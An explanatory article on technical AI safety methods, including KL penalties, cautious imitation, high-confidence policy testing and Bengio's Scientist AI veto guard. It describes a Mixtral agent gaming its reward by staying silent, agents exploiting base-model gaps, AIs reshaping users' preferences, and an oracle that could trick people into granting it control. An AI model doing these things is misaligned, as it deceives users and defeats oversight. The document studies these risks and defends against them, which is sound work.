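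The method assumes that the user's forecasts are sound until something corrupts them. If she reports a 1% chance of failing within the hour and the true figure is 10%, the chance that at least one of the five courses leads to failure can reach 41%. Kosoy later wrote that the first version of the proposal was not entirely right and linked to a better one.

The user's judgment also limits what such an AI can achieve. A chess program that used this method would keep steering towards positions that its user judges good but could reach only by luck. It would play much better than the user, but it would miss strong moves that lead to positions she misjudges. Kosoy accepts that an AI without this constraint might outperform it.

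### A penalty for moving away from a base model

Developers use a similar limit to keep a language model from exploiting its reward model's errors during training. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they typically subtract a penalty for departing from a base model, often the same language model before this stage of training. They maximise

reward − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities π(a) are from the base model's probabilities b(a):

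KL = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/b(a)).

Suppose the base model pays without asking 1% of the time and asks first the other 99%. If the trained model pays without asking half the time, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61,

measured in units called nats. If it always pays without asking, the divergence is ln(100), or about 4.61 nats. For an action that the base model never takes, it is infinite.

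Weakening the penalty can make the trained model far more likely to pay without asking. If paying without asking earns one extra unit of reward, the model does best by doing so 2.7% of the time when β is 1 and 99.6% of the time when β is 0.1.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also has a divergence of 4.61 nats from its baseline, but it never makes any action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the baseline. A limit on KL divergence restricts only an average, so a model with a limit of 4.61 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to about 38%.

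*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that staying close to the base model keeps cheating rare only if the base model rarely cheats. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it, and adds that some recent large-scale training succeeded without one. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), the penalty preserved calibration and factual accuracy but reduced the gains in mathematical reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards regions where the reward is more accurate.

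### When the base model is only a prediction of the user

The base model is usually a learned prediction of what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that staying close to this prediction doesn't guarantee staying close to what people would actually do. Suppose the user never sends money to strangers, but the base model gives this a 1% chance because it was trained on too little of her behaviour to rule it out. A trained model that sends money to strangers 1% of the time then incurs no penalty for doing so, although its divergence from the user's own behaviour is infinite.

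Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It penalises a predictor heavily for giving a low probability to something the user does, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something she never does.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove a stronger result about an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight:

1. For each model of the user, the predictor also considers a twin. The twin behaves identically until some new event happens, such as the first payment above €10,000, and then does whatever earns the most reward.
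2. The twin's program needs extra code to recognise the event and pursue the reward. If this takes 30 bits, the twin starts with about a billionth of the original model's weight.
3. Until the event happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data about the user can reduce the twin's share.
4. When the event happens, the predictor therefore gives reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about one in a billion. The trained agent can switch to that behaviour for a penalty of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats.

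This is the total for the rest of the agent's life. A realistic program would be longer, but even 1,000 bits is only 693 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per decision over a million decisions. The agent can also imitate the user while it waits for a suitable event, which adds nothing to the total, and such events keep occurring no matter how much data the predictor has.

These twins resemble the models that predict ruin, which keep a pessimistic agent cautious. Here they have the opposite effect, because the agent benefits from any behaviour that its base model can't exclude.

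Other measures of distance may be worse. If designers limited the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, the agent could move some probability to the actions with the most reward, even if the base model were a perfect copy of the user and she would never take those actions.

### The silent teacher

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the original model as both the student and the base model. A separate program scored the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward the more positive they were. The researchers found it hard to set a fixed penalty that worked, so they gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation.

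The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, because its silence tended to produce silence from the student. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty messages used much of the agent's budget for diverging from the base model. After that, the base model assigned a higher probability to empty messages, so sending more used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which let it fit more replies into the conversation.

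With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who wrote things like "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the trained one about 85% of the time with a budget of 10 nats and 89% with 20.

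The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a model behaves like its base model.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with only a small penalty, switch to a simple behaviour that people would rarely show. The argument about more capable agents also depends on the highest-reward behaviour usually being simple, which the experiment doesn't test. Mixtral is far weaker than current models and only roughly similar to the ideal predictor in the proof.

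### Imitation that declines to act when unsure

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues summarise the usual approach as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" and propose replacing it with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their base model would be the cautious imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

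Suppose one plausible model of the user gives a 70% chance that she picks the hotel near the church and a 30% chance that she picks the one near the reception, while another gives 40% and 60%. The imitator picks the first hotel with probability 40% and the second with probability 30%, and asks her the remaining 30% of the time. If either model gives zero probability that she would transfer her savings, the imitator never transfers them on its own.

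In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's simulated travel agency, the demonstrator would choose a particular set of restaurant features for a client 22% of the time. After 1,000 steps, the plausible models' estimates of that figure still ranged from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

As long as the true model of the user is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the user would. Any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the user. To stay in the set, a model must have at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all likelier models. If the true model has prior probability w, the probability that it always stays in the set is at least 1 − α/w.

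Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks less and less often, but with ten actions, w at one in 1,000 and α at one in 100,000, the proof allows more than 10²³ steps on which the chance of asking is at least 10%. With the same numbers, their limit on harmful events rules out nothing unless the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is below about 10^(−2,700,000), so it is most useful for things she would never do. The limits may be far too pessimistic, since the imitator asked on only about 1.5% of steps in the simulation. However, nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model.

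Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that can run on existing models. It needs several models, of which some number s are safe, though nobody has to know which. For three models with s = 2, it works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the three models would give that answer.
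3. Divide the average of the two lowest probabilities by the average of all three, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. If the answer fails, try again, up to R times. After that, abstain.

If three models would book a refundable room with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%, and one of them proposes it, the method accepts the proposal 87.5% of the time. If one model would transfer the user's savings 60% of the time and the other two would do so one time in a million, the method accepts a proposed transfer about five times in a million. In general, the risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where R is the number of attempts. With ten attempts, the risk of the transfer is at most one in 100,000.

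The guarantee doesn't require anyone to define harm or to have a correct model of the user, but it gives no protection if all the models make the same mistake. It also applies to one request at a time, so the risks from many requests add up. Above all, the models have to agree often enough. With R = 10, the method abstains on about one in 1,000 requests if the averages in step 3 give each attempt a 50% chance of accepting an answer, and on 90% of requests if that chance is 1%. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little because of chance differences in their training. A travel assistant could reduce this problem by applying the method to a short list of actions, such as "book", "ask" and "wait", and leaving the wording of its emails to a single model.

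## How can an AI adapt to its user gradually and safely?

A fixed limit on how far an assistant may depart from its user's habits does not loosen over time. To become more useful as it learns, the assistant has to change its own policy. It can do this safely by making one change at a time, and only when the evidence shows with high confidence that the change is acceptable.

### Testing a change before adopting it

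Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed a procedure for this. Suppose the travel assistant has always asked before booking a refundable room, and could now start booking some of them on its own. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It splits its records of past requests into a small part for searching and a larger part for testing. The 2015 paper uses one-fifth and four-fifths.
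2. It searches the small part for a promising change, such as "book without asking if the room costs less than €150".
3. On the larger part, it compares the rooms it would have booked with the user's actual answers. From this it calculates an upper confidence bound on how often she would have rejected its choice.
4. If the bound is below an agreed limit, it adopts the change. Otherwise it keeps asking.

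The assistant needs separate test data because a search through many candidates tends to find one that looks good by luck. If each harmful change has a 5% chance of passing the test and the assistant tests two, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With twenty independent tests, it is 64%.

One way to calculate the bound is Hoeffding's inequality:

bound = average harm in the test + R × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

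Here m is the number of test cases, δ is the allowed chance of error, and R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible harm in one case. Suppose a room the user would have rejected counts as 1 and any other room as 0, so R is 1. The limit is 10% and δ is 5%. In 500 test cases, the assistant would have chosen wrongly 20 times, or 4%. The bound is

0.04 + √(ln 20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.04 + 0.055 = 9.5%,

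so the assistant adopts the change. With only 200 cases and 8 mistakes, the error rate is still 4% but the bound is 12.7%, so the assistant keeps asking.

Other bounds need less data but make assumptions that may be false. In simulations of a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, a bound without such assumptions allowed improvements after 900 recorded runs. A method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data could allow them after as few as 50, though its true error rate can exceed the allowed rate δ. In practice, harmful changes passed less than 0.6% of the time, compared with the allowed 5%.

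The hotel test is easy because the user's answer shows whether the assistant would have chosen well. Often, though, the records show only what happened under the old policy. In that case, Thomas and colleagues use importance weighting, which counts a recorded case more heavily if the new policy would make it more likely. If the old policy sent reminders at breakfast 10% of the time and the new one would do so 50% of the time, each recorded breakfast reminder counts five times. R then rises to 5, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 25 times as many cases. The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, so doubling the probability of each of ten actions in a row gives a weight of 1,024. This is a statistical reason to adapt gradually, since old records can support a small change much more easily than a large one.

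### Dividing the error allowance

An assistant that keeps improving will run many tests, each with some chance, at most δ, of letting a harmful change through. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) stated that the chance of at least one bad policy getting through over k rounds of testing is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after twenty tests, including failed ones, so an assistant that tested a new change every night would have no guarantee left after twenty nights.

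Designers can instead fix the total allowance and divide it among the tests. The table shows how many cases each test needs if the total is 5%, the limit on harm is 10%, and the assistant errs in 4% of cases.

| Planned tests | Allowance for each test | Cases needed for each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 417 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 736 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1,056 |

Dividing the allowance by 100 multiplies the number of cases needed by only about 2.5. If designers don't know how many tests there will be, they can give test number n an allowance of 5%/(n(n + 1)). The allowances are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and their total never exceeds 5%. The hundredth test would need about 1,700 cases.

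The assistant also needs fresh test data after each accepted change, because the old data helped determine which policy it now follows. Daedalus, the repeated version of the 2015 algorithm, discards its test data at that point. Its designers recommend a variant that keeps the data, because they expect the gain from larger tests to outweigh the small bias from reusing it.

The standard of comparison should stay fixed as well. If each new policy is allowed to be 1% worse than the one it replaces, fifty changes could make the assistant almost 40% worse without any of them failing the test. Thomas and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by comparing every new policy's performance with that of the original.

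### From blood sugar to language models

The 2015 method protects only against a fall in overall performance. An assistant using it could book cheaper trips on average and still strand its user more often. The 2019 "Seldonian" framework of Thomas and colleagues lets the user define harm separately from performance. In their simulation of insulin dosing, a standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment with one to five months of data.

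*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same procedure to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses people's comparisons of answers to learn two scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm. It then trains a model to maximize the helpfulness score while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average harm score below a threshold. The pessimism makes the model more likely to pass the final test, which calculates an upper bound on its average harm score using prompts held back from training. If the bound is too high, the method returns "no solution found", and the developers can keep the old model.

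Under the theorem, the method returns a model with an unacceptable average cost with probability at most δ. This assumes that the average cost in the test follows a bell curve, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The theorem also defines harm by the learned cost score, so it doesn't cover harms that the score misses.

An average harm score can also hide rare disasters, because very harmless answers can score below zero, and many of them can offset one terrible answer. If one answer in 10,000 is disastrous, a test with 4,000 prompts, as in the main experiments, has a 67% chance of producing none.

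Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that also separates helpfulness from harm but has no final test. An OpenAI model judged the answers to 100 prompts:

| Model | More helpful: HC-RLHF / tie / Safe RLHF | Less harmful: HC-RLHF / tie / Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 55 / 15 / 30 | 46 / 25 / 29 |
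| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 / 14 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |

The smallest model followed a similar trend. Chittepu and colleagues also used this model to check the guarantee, with δ at 10%, and found no unsafe model in 30 runs, just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed the final test, so the runs are no evidence that the test would stop an unsafe model. In another experiment, they tightened the cost threshold in steps, running each setting only once. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest thresholds, while HC-RLHF met all five.

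### Choosing how large a change to make

These tests accept or reject a whole change. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead use records from a safe policy to decide how far to move towards a new one. They multiply the safe policy's probability for each action by a number β, take the smaller of this product and the new policy's probability, and rescale the resulting values to add up to 1.

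Suppose the safe policy books without asking 10% of the time and the new policy 80% of the time. When β is 0.2, the combined policy still books without asking 10% of the time. That share rises to 20% when β is 0.5, 50% when it is 2 and 80% when it is 8. The method starts with a small β and raises it as long as the estimated risk, including an allowance for one unseen case, stays within the user's limit.

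The average risk then stays below the limit plus a term that depends on how much a single record could change the choice of β. The proof uses exact weights that are impractical to compute, so the experiments approximate them. Because the guarantee is an average over possible sets of records, an unlucky set could still produce a policy that is much too bold. A Seldonian test directly limits the chance of getting such a policy. Prinster and colleagues also point out that their guarantee is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy than for judging whether a particular action is safe.

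Caution did not always reduce performance. In a simulated task modelled on the design of biological molecules, over 80% of proposals were unusable when the system had no limit on risk. A moderate limit led to slightly better designs, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts.

### Experimenting with saved-up performance

An AI can't learn some things from old records, such as whether the user would like a hotel she has never tried. Researchers study such choices as bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and learns how good each one is only by trying it. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) consider a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a baseline at all times, not just at the end.

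A common version of the constraint, given in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is that after every number of rounds t,

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × baseline reward per round.

The number α is the share of the baseline's performance that the agent may lose. According to *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), a small α suits a manager who tolerates only small losses, and a large one suits a manager willing to take risks.

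Suppose the user's usual hotel is worth 0.8 per trip, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is 10%. The assistant has to average at least 0.72, so each stay at the usual hotel saves up 0.08. A new hotel might be worth 0 and use up 0.72, so the assistant can first try one after nine ordinary trips. If the new hotel turns out to be worth 0.9, the assistant can try another on the next trip. If it is worth 0, the assistant has to book the usual hotel for nine more trips before trying another. With α at 1%, the first experiment would have to wait until after 99 ordinary trips.

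*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) explains that conservative bandit algorithms apply this rule at every step. They calculate which action an ordinary exploring algorithm would choose, and take it if the constraint would still hold. Otherwise they follow the baseline. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm is close to the best possible under the constraint when rewards are random.

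The constraint protects the total value of the user's trips, not of each one. After 1,000 ordinary trips, the assistant could give her 111 worthless ones in a row without breaking it. To prevent this, designers would need to limit the loss on each trip as well, or let the room for losses built up on earlier trips expire.

The calculation also assumes that one trip doesn't affect the next. If an experiment makes the user miss a connection, returning to her usual habits won't immediately restore what she lost. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* notes that when actions have lasting effects, choosing the baseline policy may not add to the savings straight away. No system can guarantee that its reward will never fall behind what the baseline would actually have earned.

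### Earning autonomy one kind of task at a time

A travel assistant could start by asking about everything, then separately earn permission to book refundable rooms, change seats, buy non-refundable tickets and transfer savings. Each kind of task would have its own test data and limit on harm. Similarly, An and colleagues envisage an assistant that acts more freely in familiar, low-risk situations and goes back to suggesting or asking when an established pattern no longer holds.

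People also differ in how much freedom they want an assistant to have. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a preference the assistant can learn, such as "Always ask before purchases over $50". The assistant learns general patterns from 1,000 simulated users, then adjusts to a real user through simple feedback. In a study, 34 participants reported more trust and satisfaction as the assistant adapted over several sessions. The assistant's decisions would still need to be tested, because users' trust can grow without the assistant deserving it.

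Adaptation is easier to keep safe if some limits stay fixed. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulate a car that adjusts to its user's stated driving preferences while keeping its long-term probability of staying safe above a set level on average. The closer this probability is to that level, the less the controller may lower it. In one version of the rule, if the level is 95% and the current probability is 99%, the next step may lower it to 97% on average, and the one after that to 96%. But a language model translates the user's words into the definition of "safe", so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that translation.

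Success with small tasks is weak evidence about large ones. If the assistant books 500 refundable rooms without a mistake, its error rate on such bookings is probably below 0.6%. Even if the same bound held for transfers of savings, it would be too high to justify acting without asking when a mistaken transfer is a thousand times as harmful as a question. The bound may not hold, because choosing a room depends on the user's taste, while a safe transfer depends on when her rent is due. Estimating the average harm also takes more cases when the stakes are higher. If one mistake can do 1,000 times as much harm, Hoeffding's inequality requires a million times as many cases for the same precision.

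As an assistant gains autonomy, it also collects less of the kind of evidence that justified giving it that autonomy. Once it books rooms without asking, it no longer learns which ones the user would have rejected. It could keep asking about one booking in twenty, chosen at random, but collecting 500 new answers would then take 10,000 bookings, and the answers would mean little if the user approved the requests without reading them.

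### When the assistant changes its user's wishes

All these tests compare the assistant's choices with what the user wants, but the assistant may change what she wants. Suppose it keeps suggesting package holidays, which are easy to book correctly, until she stops wanting anything else. She approves a larger share of its choices, and each update passes its test. More data would only make the assistant more confident that it was serving her well.

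Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In an ordinary planning problem, one reward function scores every action, but in theirs the score also depends on θ, the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same action may score high under the person's current θ and low under their later θ. Designers have to decide which of these scores the AI should maximise.

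In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him, because that gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, which is more than leaving him alone would. It never stops showing him conspiracy theories, because he would return to his original views if it did.

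Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can change permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent manipulation. A recommender system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though this makes users trust it less later.

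### Which wishes should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards. The table shows what the AI would do with Bob under each one, starting from his original views, and what can go wrong in other cases.

| Wishes that count | What the AI does with Bob | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Present wishes, at each step | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | The AI gains by making wishes easier to satisfy |
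| Final wishes, looking back | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial wishes | Leaves him alone | The AI may prevent legitimate changes of mind |
| Wishes he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | The AI can't help him improve on them, and may still influence him |
| Present wishes, with any influence on them forbidden | Leaves him alone | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
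| Present wishes, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | The AI is less capable and may still choose clickbait |
| One set of wishes chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| All the wishes he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Doing nothing may be the only option they all accept |

Current systems resemble the standards that do worst here. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time go by what users want at each moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chatbots to the final-wishes standard, because people rate an answer only after reading it.

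Counting the wishes that a person would have had without the AI may not solve the problem. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never pursue it on his own and would hate the life if he did. He would still have this ambition without the AI, so an AI that serves it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. The same happens if the AI serves the wishes he had at the start.

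The mathematics alone can't show which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues show that the numbers in Bob's example also fit stories in which the influence seems welcome. An assistant that gets a nervous user to take her first trip abroad might have the same scores as one that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Knowing the user better wouldn't resolve this either, because the analysis already assumes that the AI knows all her possible wishes and how its actions would change them.

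The last standard in the table comes closest to guaranteeing against rash action. It permits a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of wishes the person could come to have. Designers could build a limited version into tested updates by requiring each change to pass under both the user's present wishes and the ones she recorded a year ago. This needs no extra error allowance, because a change that is unacceptable under either set of wishes can get through only if the test for that set wrongly passes it.

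However, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, it can be hard to say what doing nothing means. Doing nothing also isn't always neutral. Suppose that in January the user tells the assistant to refuse any request for a long-haul flight that year, and in June she asks it to book one. Her January and June wishes conflict, so the assistant does nothing. But that is what she asked for in January, and she may no longer want it.

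## Can a separate predictor block actions that may cause harm?

Testing a new policy limits how much harm it does on average, but doesn't check individual actions, such as a payment an assistant is about to make. A separate predictor could estimate the chance that each action the agent proposes will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is above a set threshold. The agent could then be an AI that nobody fully understands, as long as the predictor is reliable.

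Developers already use guard models in this role. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes several, including one that classifies prompts and responses and one that runs code to check an agent's behaviour. But *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that guards built on language models can make violations less likely but can't rule them out.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), proposes a predictor that would come with a bound on the risk:

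1. The predictor considers every explanation of the world that a computer program can express. As in Golden Handcuffs, each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight.
2. It updates these weights on the data so far by Bayes' rule.
3. For each proposed action, it searches for a hypothesis that is plausible and predicts harm. The test is whether the hypothesis's posterior, multiplied by the chance of harm it predicts, exceeds a threshold.
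4. If it finds one, it blocks the action. Otherwise the agent may go ahead.

The true hypothesis should be among the plausible ones, so if an action will do harm, at least one plausible hypothesis should predict that harm. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses similar worst-case reasoning to make its own plans, whereas here only the guard has to be cautious.

### Three explanations of a bank account

Suppose the assistant is about to pay for the Lisbon trip on Monday, and the user's rent is due on Wednesday. The guard blocks any payment with more than a 10% chance of leaving the rent unpaid. It uses three hypotheses about her salary. Compared with the first, the second takes one more bit to describe and the third takes two more, so their prior weights are in the ratio 4:2:1. Her bank statements are four times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the third, and 1.5 times as likely under the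 second as under the third.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | Chance of missing the rent | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her salary arrives on Tuesday, as usual | 57% | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Her payday varies slightly | 29% | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| She has changed jobs and won't be paid until next month | 14% | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

The average risk is the total of the last column, about 6%, so a guard that used the average would allow the payment. A cautious guard uses the risk from the hypothesis with the largest number in the last column. Here that is the third hypothesis, which predicts a 90% risk, so the guard blocks the payment.

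In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove that under this rule, after enough data, the risk predicted by the chosen hypothesis is never lower than the true risk. They don't establish how much data is enough. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source, that no two hypotheses make identical predictions, and that the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior probability above zero.

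An agent's observations are seldom independent, because what it does today affects what it sees tomorrow. The paper's second rule covers this case, and it selects plausible hypotheses in the same way as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator. A hypothesis is plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all likelier hypotheses. The guard then uses the highest risk under any plausible hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has prior w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w, this estimate never falls below the true risk.

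With α at 2%, the guard keeps all three hypotheses and blocks the payment. The guarantee then holds with probability at least 86% (1 − 0.02 × 7), even if the least likely hypothesis is true. With α at 10%, the guard drops the third hypothesis and allows the payment, but if that hypothesis is true, the minimum probability that the guarantee holds is only 30%.

More data can lower the bound. Suppose the assistant finds a new payslip from the user's usual employer, which is 20 times less likely if she has changed jobs. The probability of the third hypothesis falls to about 0.3%. With α at 2%, the guard drops that hypothesis, the bound falls from 90% to 5%, and the assistant can pay. A designer who wanted a 99% guarantee would need α below about 0.14%, and the guard would then block the payment until the assistant found a second piece of evidence as strong as the payslip.

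### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated agent choosing between ten slot machines. Each machine has ten yes-or-no features, some of which raise its average payout. The agent doesn't know which ones, so there are 1,024 hypotheses. If a payout is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the machines with the highest average payouts are also the most likely to explode. A game lasts at most 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

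The second rule's performance depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guard blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guard blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the rule did about as well as a guard that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first rule, whose assumptions were false here, was about as cautious as the second rule with a low α. The experiment shows that the guards can prevent harm, but it gives little reason to prefer the worst-case rules to the average.

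Even when a guard was given the true hypothesis, many agents died if it allowed a 10% risk per round. If every round carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds would be 93%.

### Keeping the predictor free of goals

A guard with goals of its own could misuse its veto. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that a skilled AI could trick people into giving it more control even if it can affect the world only by answering questions. A guard rewarded when its warnings come true might also cause the harm it predicts. For example, it might predict that the user will miss her flight and then block the taxi that would have taken her to the airport.

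Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The organisation is developing "Scientist AI", a predictor meant to understand the world without preferring any outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes keeping the predictor free of goals by, for example, training it on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world.

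Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the theory in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their training data separates facts from claims. If a hotel promises free cancellation in an email, the data records that the hotel wrote this, and the predictor estimates separately whether it is true. The separation is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor may forecast those effects, but the developers may not choose between versions of it according to how events turned out.

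The guard then compares the chance of harm if the system acts with the chance if it does not. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

A guard that compares odds can block a small increase in risk but allow a larger one. If it blocks any action that at least doubles the odds of harm, it blocks one that raises the risk from 1% to 3% but allows one that raises it from 50% to 60%. Designers would need a separate limit on the total risk to stop the second action.

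The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that adds more than a set amount of risk even with the guard in place. This chance is at most

C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the training target equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

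Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). But the errors may not be independent, because a single flaw, such as trusting any message that sounds caring, could cause most of them. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but also that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. The proof is short because it assumes that C is finite, and the bound is useful only if C × R is small.

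The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For a travel assistant, these mistakes may matter most, since one wrongly approved transfer could cost the user their savings.

Scientist AI is still under development. The 2026 paper states what the method for separating facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't supply a complete algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components at scale. The immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent checks and operational controls.

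### What a guaranteed safe assistant would need

Bengio also co-authored the "guaranteed safe AI" framework, which requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the veto design, the weighted hypotheses are the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the bound on risk serves as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded. The table applies some of these levels to the travel assistant.

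| Component | What it must deliver | A weaker version | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | The effect of each payment on the user's balance, bills and bookings | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked (3) |
| Safety specification (0–7) | A definition of unacceptable results | "Don't harm the user", as interpreted by a black-box AI (2) | A hand-written rule to leave enough money for all bills due within 30 days (3) |
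| Verifier (0–10) | Assurance that a proposed payment meets the specification | A standard set of tests (2) | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure (9) |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Bengio's bound would reach level 9 if a computer could calculate it exactly. A neural network's approximation, which only gets closer to the bound with more computation, would be nearer level 6.

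The world model can list everything the user might do instead of predicting exactly what she will do, and the verifier can check the plan against each possibility. For example, if she might lend a friend €200 before Wednesday, the assistant has to leave enough money for the rent whether or not she does.

Ordinary software can check actions against simple rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* calls such checks symbolic guardrails and describes them as a practical way to guarantee specific requirements. For example, a program can add up the bills due this month and reject any payment that would leave too little to cover them, but this protects the user only if the list of bills is complete. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that software can formally analyse, which could extend verification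 to things nobody has written down.

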